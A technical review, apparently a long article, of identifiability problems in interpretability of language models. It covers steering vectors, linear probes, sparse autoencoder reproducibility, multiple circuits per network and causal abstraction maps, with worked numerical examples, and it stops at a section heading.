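At its last layer, a language model summarizes the text so far as a vector h, and it has a fixed vector u for each word it could output next. The word's score is h·u, and its probability is proportional to exp(h·u). Take any invertible matrix A, replace every h by Ah and every u by A⁻ᵀu, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose. Then

(Ah)·(A⁻ᵀu) = hᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀu = h·u,

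so no prediction changes, but the angles between the vectors usually do. Here is a two-dimensional case with A = [1 0; −1 1]:

| | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Context h | (2, −1) | (2, −3) |
| "king" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| "queen" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "roi" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| "reine" | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

Both versions give the four words scores of 0, 2, −1 and 1, so both predict "queen" with a probability of 64%. The direction from male to female ("queen" minus "king") is perpendicular to the direction from English to French ("roi" minus "king") in the original, but the angle between them is 45° in the transformed version.

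Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that steering vectors and probes transform differently under a change of coordinates. A steering vector v is added to h, so it becomes Av, while a probe's weights w become A⁻ᵀw. In the original coordinates, (1, 0) can serve as both. It reads gender from h, and adding it to h raises the scores of "queen" and "reine" by 1 without favouring either language. In the transformed coordinates, (1, 0) still reads gender, but adding it raises "queen" and "roi" by 1 and "reine" by 2, making the output more French as well as more female. The vector that changes only gender is now (1, −1). This may partly explain Bajwa and Poesio's finding that the direction that best detects a behaviour need not be the best for steering.

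Some properties, such as the number of dimensions a set of vectors spans, stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates. Cosines stay the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, and lengths only under rotations and reflections.

The same freedom exists inside real models. An attention head selects earlier words by multiplying the current word's *query* vector with each earlier word's *key* vector. An invertible change to the queries and a compensating change to the keys leave these products intact but can alter the cosines between keys. Yao and colleagues note that KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity, could therefore discard different words in two networks that compute the same function. They accept that the angles are real properties of a trained network, since training produces one particular set of weights,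 but argue that researchers must show that the angles recur across training runs before drawing more general conclusions from them.

### The causal inner product

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions of it. In the first, the differences between "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman" and similar pairs all point the same way. In the second, a linear probe can read the concept from h. In the third, adding some vector to h changes this concept and no other. They prove that the shared direction of the word pairs, if there is one, also works as a probe, but turning it into a steering vector requires a choice of geometry.

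Their proposal uses concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language. English-to-French and English-to-Russian can't, because a word can't be in both target languages. A *causal inner product* aᵀMb makes the directions of any two independently varying concepts perpendicular. If such an M exists and the directions of these concepts span the space, multiplying a concept's word-pair direction by M gives its steering vector.

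To estimate M, Park and colleagues assume that freely varying concepts are uncorrelated among words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Under this assumption, the inverse of the word vectors' covariance matrix can serve as M. For the four transformed words, this inverse is [4 −4; −4 8]. It makes gender and language perpendicular again. Multiplying it by the gender direction (1, 0) gives (4, −4), which points the same way as the correct steering vector (1, −1).

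The result depends on the assumption that gender and language are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If the vocabulary had a second word with the same vector as "king" and another with the same vector as "reine", the two concepts would be correlated. In the original coordinates, the method would then steer along (3, −1), pushing the output away from French as well as towards female words.

Even if the assumption holds, it doesn't determine M. In d dimensions, perpendicularity leaves d numbers free. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and they use a convention. For example, in the original coordinates, M = [1 0; 0 1] and M = [1 0; 0 9] both make gender and language perpendicular, but the angle between the directions from "king" to "queen" and from "king" to "reine" is 45° under the first and 72° under the second.

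Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on the final layer of LLaMA-2 7B and found that most pairs were nearly perpendicular under the inner product they proposed. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found similar patterns for joy and sadness, for categories made of random words, and for word vectors from an untrained model. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular too (the cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.022 for d = 2,048), so near-perpendicularity is weak evidence that a geometry reflects meaning.

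In another experiment, steering from "king" to "queen" did not affect the choice between "king" and "King". This result adds little, because at the final layer the effect of one concept's steering vector on another word pair is exactly their causal inner product. In a more informative test, a French-to-Spanish direction computed from word pairs separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male-to-female direction did not. This outcome doesn't depend on M, so it supports a linear representation of language but not this choice of geometry.

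The method also needs pairs of single words that differ only in the concept, so *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) instead computes directions from differences in activations. This makes it possible to study concepts that depend on context.

### What identical predictions determine

For the final layer, changes of coordinates can be the only ambiguity. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) adapts a theorem by Roeder and colleagues about two models that give every next word the same probability after every text. If both models use d-dimensional vectors, and in at least one of them the context vectors span all d dimensions and so do the differences between word vectors, then an invertible matrix relates the two models' vectors, as in the example above.

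The proof is short. Choose a reference word with vector u₀. The log-odds of any other word against it are h·(u − u₀), so these products must agree in both models. Now choose d words for which the differences u − u₀ are linearly independent, and make them the columns of a matrix G. Let G̃ and h̃ be the corresponding quantities in the second model. For every text,

Gᵀh = G̃ᵀh̃, and therefore h = G⁻ᵀG̃ᵀh̃.

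The matrix G⁻ᵀG̃ᵀ is the same for every text, and it is invertible because the vectors h span all d dimensions.

If the vectors don't span the space, only the parts that affect the products are determined in this way. For example, if the context vectors have three coordinates but all the word vectors lie in a plane, the context vectors can vary arbitrarily in the direction perpendicular to that plane without changing any prediction. Marconato and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this case that also covers models with different numbers of dimensions.

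They then show that certain linear properties, if they concern only the parts that matter for prediction, hold in either all or none of the models that make the same predictions. One such property is whether a linear probe on a text's vector can reproduce the answer the model gives when someone appends "Is the text written in English?" An investigator can therefore learn from predictions whether such a probe exists, but not the angle between two such probes.

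The theorem applies only when two models make exactly equal predictions and share a vocabulary. Two models trained on the same data would meet these conditions if both learned the true distribution of text. Marconato and colleagues doubt that this happens in practice, partly because these models give every sequence a nonzero probability, including many that never occur. The theorem also does not cover the intermediate layers where researchers usually steer.

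### Vectors that later layers ignore

A steering vector can be ambiguous even when the network and its coordinates are fixed. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, describe the effect of adding αv at some layer by a first-order approximation:

change in word scores ≈ αJv,

where the matrix J contains the derivative of each score with respect to each activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ steer alike for small α. The vectors v₀ with this property form the *null space* of J. If it contains anything besides zero, infinitely many directions have the same first-order effect as v.

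This argument holds if the null space has the required size, but J depends on the prompt. If J is (1, 0) for one prompt and (0, 1) for another, each has a null space, but no nonzero vector is in both null spaces. A different steering vector has the same effect on all prompts only if there is a nonzero v₀ that every J maps to zero.

As evidence of a large null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that activations varied appreciably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in one model and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in another. But later layers could still respond to changes in directions where activations rarely vary. The study also used only 200 prompts, with one activation per prompt, so the data couldn't vary in more than 199 dimensions for any model. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify that the directions in which activations barely vary are the same ones that later layers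 ignore.

### Random perturbations of steering vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath then steered the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards formality, politeness, positive sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, the steering vector v was the average difference in activations between 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They added random unit vectors perpendicular to v and had classifiers rate the answers to 100 new prompts. They compared the ratings with and without the random vector using *Cohen's d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, and they count anything below 0.2 as equivalent.

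The formula for v doesn't scale it to length 1, so v may be much longer than the unit vector added to it. If v has length 10, adding the unit vector turns it by only about 6°, so similar behaviour would be unsurprising.

A vector perpendicular to v isn't necessarily in the null space, either. Another test in the same paper added perpendicular vectors as long as v and measured the word scores directly. These vectors changed the scores 54% to 105% as much as v did, whereas a vector in the null space should hardly have changed them. Some of this change may be a shift common to all words, which wouldn't affect the probabilities, but the result doesn't suggest that these directions have no effect.

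Venkatesh and Kurapath stress a different comparison, in which adding a perpendicular vector moved the scores less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacement also removes v, so it changes the activations by a vector about √2 times as long. If all directions mattered equally, the addition would move the scores 1/√2, or 71%, as far as the replacement. The measured figures were 67% to 73% for Qwen and 47% to 68% for Llama. The Llama result is consistent with v having more effect in that model than a random vector.

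A small d alone doesn't establish equivalence, because d is also zero when neither vector has any effect. The effect of v must also be compared with no steering. Different answers can also receive the same average rating. And d wasn't always small, reaching about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness in a test with several kinds of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier ratings, but d already divides by the spread of the ratings, so extra noise should tend to lower it.

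They also compared v with the main direction of variation in the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and d stayed below 0.27. They consider the pair with a cosine of −0.54 especially striking because its d was only 0.19. But if the part of the second vector perpendicular to v had no effect, that vector would steer against the trait at about half strength. Either the perpendicular part did have an effect, or neither vector changed the ratings much. Neither possibility supports the null-space explanation.

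These experiments therefore don't show how large the ambiguity is in practice. A direct test would be to find vectors that J maps close to zero on many prompts, scale them to the length of v, and check whether adding them leaves the outputs the same. If such vectors exist, choosing among directions that differ only by them doesn't affect steering at low strength. The choice would still matter to someone who reads v as the model's representation of honesty, or who reuses v after further training has changed the later layers.

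*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, another version of the paper, lists four assumptions that could restore identifiability: statistical independence, sparsity, several environments and consistency across layers. The first three come from a more general theory. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their experiments don't test whether these assumptions restore identifiability.

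### Recovering hidden variables

Independent component analysis is a method for recovering hidden variables from observed mixtures of them, assuming that the variables are statistically independent. If the mixing can be any invertible nonlinear function, independence isn't enough to identify them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi et al.) cites Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) for this result.

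Two variables are enough to see why. Let c₁ and c₂ be independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Stretch each into a standard normal variable, giving z₁ and z₂. Then rotate them by 45°:

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, z₂′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Rotating independent standard normal variables produces independent standard normal variables. Mapping z₁′ and z₂′ back to the range from 0 to 1 therefore gives two new variables that are independent and uniform like the originals, although each new variable depends on both original ones. For example, (0.84, 0.50) becomes (0.76, 0.76). All the steps are reversible, so a different mixing function produces the same observations from the new variables.

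More information can rule out such alternatives. Suppose we also record an *auxiliary variable*, such as the source of each text, and z₁ has variance 4 in texts from a second source while z₂ still has variance 1. The rotated variables then have correlation 0.6 in those texts, so they are no longer independent. Data from several environments can rule out alternatives in the same way. General theorems require enough variation of this kind to exclude every alternative, not just one rotation.

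Sparsity can help when observations come in pairs. If only c₁ changes between two texts, the original description has one changed variable and the rotated description has two, so sparsity favors the original. *Causal representation learning* uses assumptions like this to recover variables that someone could in principle intervene on. Joshi and colleagues give the example of *sparse shift autoencoders*, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. If the changes are diverse enough, these autoencoders provably recover the concepts up to order and scale. They can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together, much as a probe can't separate labels that always agree.

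### Sparse autoencoders from different seeds

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) used in the truth-probe experiment also rely on sparsity, allowing each activation to use only a few features from the dictionary. In theory, this can make the features unique. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves uniqueness under restrictive conditions when nearly every activation contains only one feature. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features per activation, but assumes a limit on their number and at least as many data points as features.

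The dictionary an SAE learns depends on the random seed used in training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared pairs of SAEs that differed only in this seed. A feature counted as shared if it had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder, which detects features, and the decoder, which adds them up. In a small model, Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared, and in Llama 3 8B, 30% were. When nine seeds were compared, about 35% of the features in a Pythia SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of these had good automatic explanations, so an interpretable feature isn't necessarily reproducible.

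Paulo and Belrose attribute disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of the training objective. Some of these optima may fit the data worse than others, so the disagreement doesn't prove non-identifiability.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and compared decoder features only. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. These are the results for SAEs that use about 60 features at a time:

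| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK (main experiment) | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible type fits the activations worst. Its penalty may lead every run to the same answer without making that answer more accurate, as the convention b = 0 does in the opening example. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of TopK features were still unstable.

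The unstable features from one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those from another, so they weren't just noise. Each run seems to have learned different directions within a shared region. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data, using 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As with a + b, the data determined the plane but not how to divide it into features. The experiment shows that this mechanism is possible, but it doesn't show that the mechanism causes all the instability in GPT-2.

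Removing unstable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Researchers who study only the stable features therefore keep most of what matters for prediction.

### One dictionary, several explanations

Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary may not determine which features are present in an activation. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the SAE can use two at a time. The activation (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first plus 1.4 times the second, and also the sum of the third and fourth. Both explanations are exact and use two features, but they have no feature in common.

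Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that such dictionaries exist and give a condition that excludes them. Let D be the matrix of features and z a list of their strengths. For some δ below 1, the condition requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for any strengths on the features found in two activations taken together. If z and z′ both explain the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0, and the left inequality forces z = z′. Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs which meet this condition will have nearly the same dictionary and strengths, apart from order and sign. The SAEs must also reconstruct the activations accurately, and the features must occur in varied combinations and strengths.

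They tried three changes to the standard TopK design, adding them one after another. The first allows negative strengths, the second encourages the condition above, and the third gives the encoder several steps to find the features. The table shows how far SAEs from different seeds agree on which features are active, as a share of the features active in either:

| Version | Artificial data | Pythia-160M |
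|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 11.3% | 39.8% |
| With negative strengths | 48.7% | 63.1% |
| With the condition encouraged | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| With a multi-step encoder | 99.7% | 37.5% |

The full method almost solves the problem on artificial data, where a sparse dictionary generated the activations. On Pythia, it reconstructs the activations best but is the least reproducible. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the encoder. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations aren't sums of a few features from a dictionary of this size, in which case better training might not make the method reproducible.

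## Several circuits and algorithms for one network

Even if researchers agreed on a network's features, they would still have to explain how it computes its output from them. Such an explanation consists of an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation passes the standard tests. They used networks small enough to check a very large share of the candidate explanations.

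### Two ways to search

A network's neurons and the connections between them form a graph. A *circuit* is a part of this graph containing at least one path from the inputs to the outputs. To test a circuit, researchers delete or overwrite the rest of the graph, then run the circuit. The *circuit error* is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full network's, so a circuit whose output differs on one of four inputs has an error of 0.25.

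One way to search is to find a circuit with low error and then interpret it neuron by neuron. The logic gate proposed for each neuron must map the truth values represented by the neuron's inputs to the truth value represented by the neuron's activation.

The other way is to propose an algorithm first and then look for activations that behave like its variables. This requires an *alignment map*, which pairs each variable with a group of neurons and translates their activations into the variable's values. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network under this map if interventions on the network, once translated, always have the same effect as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition, which lets the map leave some neurons out, and also defines approximate versions, because an all-or-nothing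 test is of limited use in practice.

### One interchange, step by step

Consider an algorithm for "p and q" that copies p to a variable V₁ and q to V₂, then outputs "V₁ and V₂". Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, compare it with a network that computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

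output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8.

An input of 1 means true and 0 means false, and a positive output means true. The network's output is correct for all four input pairs. For example, (1, 1) gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, and (0, 1) gives −0.34 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −1.20.

To test whether h₁ plays the role of V₁, an *interchange intervention* moves a value from one run to another:

1. Run the algorithm and the network on a source input, here (1, 1), and record V₁ = true and h₁ = 0.60.
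2. Run both on a base input, here (0, 1), but overwrite V₁ with true and h₁ with 0.60.
3. Compare the outputs. The algorithm computes "true and true", which is true. The network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means false.

The algorithm is therefore not a causal abstraction of the network under this map, even though their outputs match on every ordinary input. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of interchanges after which their outputs match. Four sources and four bases give 16 interchanges for V₁, and this is the only one that fails, so the IIA is 94%. Rotating the two activations before the interchange raises the IIA to 100%, so the failure came from the map, not the algorithm.

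### Every explanation of exclusive-or

Exclusive-or (XOR) is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute it. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed every combination of logic gates consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

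They also searched in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and trying every way of pairing their intermediate steps with neurons. They found 159 *perfect minimal mappings*, which have an IIA of 1 and exclude mappings that a more inclusive one already covers. Both algorithms had such mappings, so the test identified neither the algorithm nor its location.

The paper's list of explanations for another XOR network shows where such numbers come from. One circuit in this network has 24 interpretations. In half of them, one neuron computes "not both" and a second computes "neither". A neuron in the next layer is high whenever the first neuron is true, so it could be copying the first neuron or computing "first neuron or second neuron". These two gates differ only when "not both" is false and "neither" is true. No input produces that combination, because if "not both" is false,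 both inputs are true, so "neither" is false too.

We therefore can't tell the two gates apart using ordinary inputs, but we could with an interchange that takes one neuron's activation from the input (1, 1) and the other's from (0, 0). If we count interpretations as distinct only when they give some neuron a different value on at least one ordinary input, only 6 of the 24 remain. These differ in the cutoff between activations that mean true and activations that mean false.

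For the same network, four of 56 candidate formulas had perfect mappings, with 12 mappings in total. The four formulas form two pairs, and swapping true and false turns one formula in each pair into the other. For example, a neuron that represents "A or B" under one formula represents "neither A nor B" under the other. Choosing between them is only a convention, and counting each pair as one formula leaves six mappings. Some of the differences among these six are substantive, since either of two neurons could represent "A or B".

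### Size, tasks and training

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

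These figures are lower bounds on the number of explanations that pass the tests. To keep the search manageable, Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits using more than about 70% of the network, although the number of interpretations grows exponentially with circuit size. They also required each gate in an interpretation to correspond to a single neuron. The number of explanations that differ in substance could still be much smaller, as the 24 interpretations show.

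Training a network on several tasks reduces the ambiguity. With three neurons per hidden layer, both counts fell significantly as the number of logic gates the network had to compute rose from one to four, but did not change significantly after that. A network that performs more tasks probably has less spare capacity for duplicate mechanisms. This is a reason to expect less ambiguity in language models, which perform many tasks, but they are also vastly larger and so may have more spare capacity.

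Better training didn't eliminate the multiple explanations. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Training to a much lower loss reduced the number of valid algorithms only modestly. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

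Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers were three neurons wide, and a search of these layers found 3,209 valid circuits. Each one, combined with the complete earlier layers, forms a circuit for the whole classifier, so the classifier has at least 3,209 circuits. The ambiguity therefore persists with more complex data, although the part they searched was no bigger than the toy networks.

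### Choosing the sparsest circuit

Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts does not always leave a single explanation. Circuits can tie, as in the earlier example of a network that outputs the larger of two copies of x, where each copy gives an equally small circuit. A sparse circuit can also have several interpretations. The circuit with 24 interpretations was among the 12 sparsest of the 59 perfect circuits in its network. And if two circuits suggest entirely different algorithms, one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject the larger one. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments.

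In language models, the sparsest circuit also depends on how much error the researcher accepts. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like "Ann and Ben went to the park, and Ben handed the ball to". A circuit is right when it gives "Ann" a higher probability than "Ben". Circuits with about 1,000 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, or *edges*, were almost always right, but one with only three edges was right 86.7% of the time.

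The circuit found also depends on what replaces the deleted parts. ACDC, a widely used method, goes through the edges and deletes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. With the same threshold, its circuits averaged 353 edges when the deleted edges carried activations from a different prompt, and 2,195 when they carried zeros.

The sparsest circuit also does not show which parts the model needs. Deleting any one of the three edges from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but deleting any two reduced it to about 31%.

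### From toy networks to language models

Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. Chen and colleagues' main experiment suggests that at least part of the problem persists at larger scales. They penalized their search for reusing edges from an earlier circuit, and found two circuits that chose the right name every time. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

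Over 20 runs, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and had only 11 edges in common. Those 11 edges alone were over 90% accurate, so circuits can share a core even when they overlap little. The three-edge circuit comes from this core, and when Chen and colleagues barred the search from using its edges, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. After they split the task by the order of the names, the search did find sparse, accurate circuits without those edges.

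Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms are active at the same time during normal operation, but the deletion test gives some reason to doubt this. Deleting the first of the two circuits from GPT-2 leaves over 90% of the second one's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, which is about chance. The second circuit may depend on the shared edges, or it may work only when most of the network is switched off. Their theorem on the existence of such circuits doesn't resolve the question, because it assumes that two sets of edges with little overlap have nearly the same effect on the output.

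Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits with different edges also compute differently. Their models were given a sequence of random words, followed by the beginning of the same sequence, and had to continue the repetition. Using words of different frequencies, they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but edges found only with words of one frequency also improved performance on words of other frequencies. In the four larger models, a core shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

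As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and their tests correctly showed that these models used different mechanisms. The tests could still have missed differences between word positions or between features inside a component.

Some of the variation between circuits comes from the order in which ACDC examines edges. If two edges do the same job, ACDC can delete the one it examines first, but then has to keep the other. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC examined attention heads, the resulting circuits together used 608 different edges, of which 174 appeared in every circuit. Many of these circuits may therefore each show part of one redundant mechanism.

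The results also depend on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of large components are similar across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, brought exhaustive search to real language models by limiting it to 12 neurons. The questions required two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and overwrote their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"). This usually made the model prefer Simba. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and looked for pairs of subsets that had no neuron in common but could each change the answer:

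| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions with two separate subsets that each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model was less confident, but only 4 of the 13 on which it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. It is plausible, though, because a few neurons can change a close decision without carrying out the whole computation. The pairs show several ways to change an answer, which is weaker than showing several mechanisms for producing it.

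The ambiguity about which edges belong to a circuit clearly exists in GPT-2 and Pythia, so the toy networks don't exaggerate it. But nobody has counted the interpretations of a language model's circuits as Méloux and colleagues did for XOR, and Makou and colleagues' results suggest that many different circuits can reflect a single algorithm.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If one network fits many descriptions, it may be easier to ask whether two networks work the same way than to say how they work. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The definition compares whole sets of implementations, so it doesn't matter that each interpretation has many circuits. The definition requires limits on the permitted alignment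 maps, because without them almost any network would count as implementing almost any algorithm.

Their test, called *Congruity*, creates variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether a variant of the first network is closer to another variant of the first or to a variant of the second. The distance depends on how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into the other's. The test repeats this n times from each network's side and counts the number of times s that the variant from the same network is at least as close. The score is

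1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks' variants are indistinguishable, each side contributes about n/2, so s is about n and the score is close to 1. If variants of the same network are closer 90% of the time, s/n = 1.8 and the score is 0.2.

Sun and Toneva first tried the test on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 transformers for each. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected degrees of similarity.

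They then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on choosing the right name. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. If the 160-million-parameter Pythia model works like the 2.8-billion-parameter one, researchers could study the smaller model and apply their conclusions to the larger.

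The evidence from these pretrained models is weaker than that from the sorting and counting task. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their activations differ even if they used the same algorithm. A better test would include two models from different families that are known to share an algorithm. Congruity also needs a circuit for each model to determine which components can be safely changed, so uncertainty about which circuit is right makes its results uncertain too.

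Sun and Toneva prove two bounds that show when similar activations are good evidence of a shared algorithm. Let D be the distance between two interpretations' sets of implementations, and r the distance between the two networks' activations. Then

(r − e)/(L + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + e′,

where e and e′ collect approximation errors and L limits how strongly a change in a circuit can affect the activations. κ₁ and κ₂ measure how far apart two implementations of the same interpretation can be. A large r therefore shows that the interpretations differ, as long as the errors are small. A small r shows that they are similar only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small too, and they are large for any algorithm that networks can implement in very different ways.

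## How flexible the map from network to algorithm may be

When an interchange intervention gives the wrong output, either the algorithm or the alignment map may be wrong. In the "p and q" network, the map was wrong, and rotating the two activations before the swap corrected it. The more kinds of map a researcher allows, the more algorithms will pass the test.

### Learning a rotation

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds such a rotation by training. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable of the algorithm gets. A training step then goes as follows:

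1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and multiply both activation vectors by the same rotation matrix W.
2. Replace the base's coordinates for the variable with the source's, and rotate the result back.
3. Run the rest of the network, and adjust W to bring the output closer to what the algorithm gives after the corresponding swap.

The network's own weights stay fixed. In the "p and q" network, the right W turns the activations by 20°:

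0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ ≈ x₁

−0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ ≈ x₂.

The swap that failed before, from (1, 1) into (0, 1), now changes the coordinates from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The network outputs 0.08, which means true, as the algorithm requires.

If a variable has one coordinate, and v is the corresponding row of W, the swap amounts to

h′ = h_base + [v·h_source − v·h_base]v.

DAS uses v both to measure how the source differs from the base and to set the direction in which the swap pushes the activations. It can give a misleading result when different parts of v serve these two purposes.

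### Any algorithm fits an unrestricted map

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any invertible function of a layer's activations. They prove that interchange interventions then can't rule out any algorithm for the task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
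- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer (*input-injectivity*).
- For every layer and every possible output, some activation vector in that layer leads to that output (*output-surjectivity*).
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output for every input.

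The proof builds the map like a lookup table. Suppose a network computes "p and q", and number its inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. The map sends the activations for input 1 to the coordinates (1, 1), those for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on, so each coordinate alone identifies the input. The first coordinate represents the algorithm's variable V₁. Swapping its value from input 4 into input 2 gives (4, 2). No ordinary input produces this pair, so the map can match it with any activation vector not yet in use.

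The choice of vector depends on the algorithm. If V₁ is a copy of p, the swap makes p true while q stays true, so the output should be true and the map sends (4, 2) to a vector that makes the network output true. Another algorithm for the same task sets V₁ to "p equals q" and outputs "V₁ and p". Here the swap makes V₁ true but p is still false, so the map sends (4, 2) to a vector that makes the network output false. Choosing vectors this way for all 12 mixed pairs gives an IIA of 100% for either algorithm. In both cases, the map computes the answer and the network only converts it into an output.

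Injectivity ensures that the coordinates can identify the input, and surjectivity ensures that a suitable vector exists. The general proof goes through the network layer by layer. An unused vector is always available because there are only countably many inputs and swaps but uncountably many activation vectors.

The conditions are fairly realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights are almost surely injective if the arithmetic is exact. Surjectivity can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary. The theorem shows only that a map exists, not that training will find it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

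### Perfect scores on random networks

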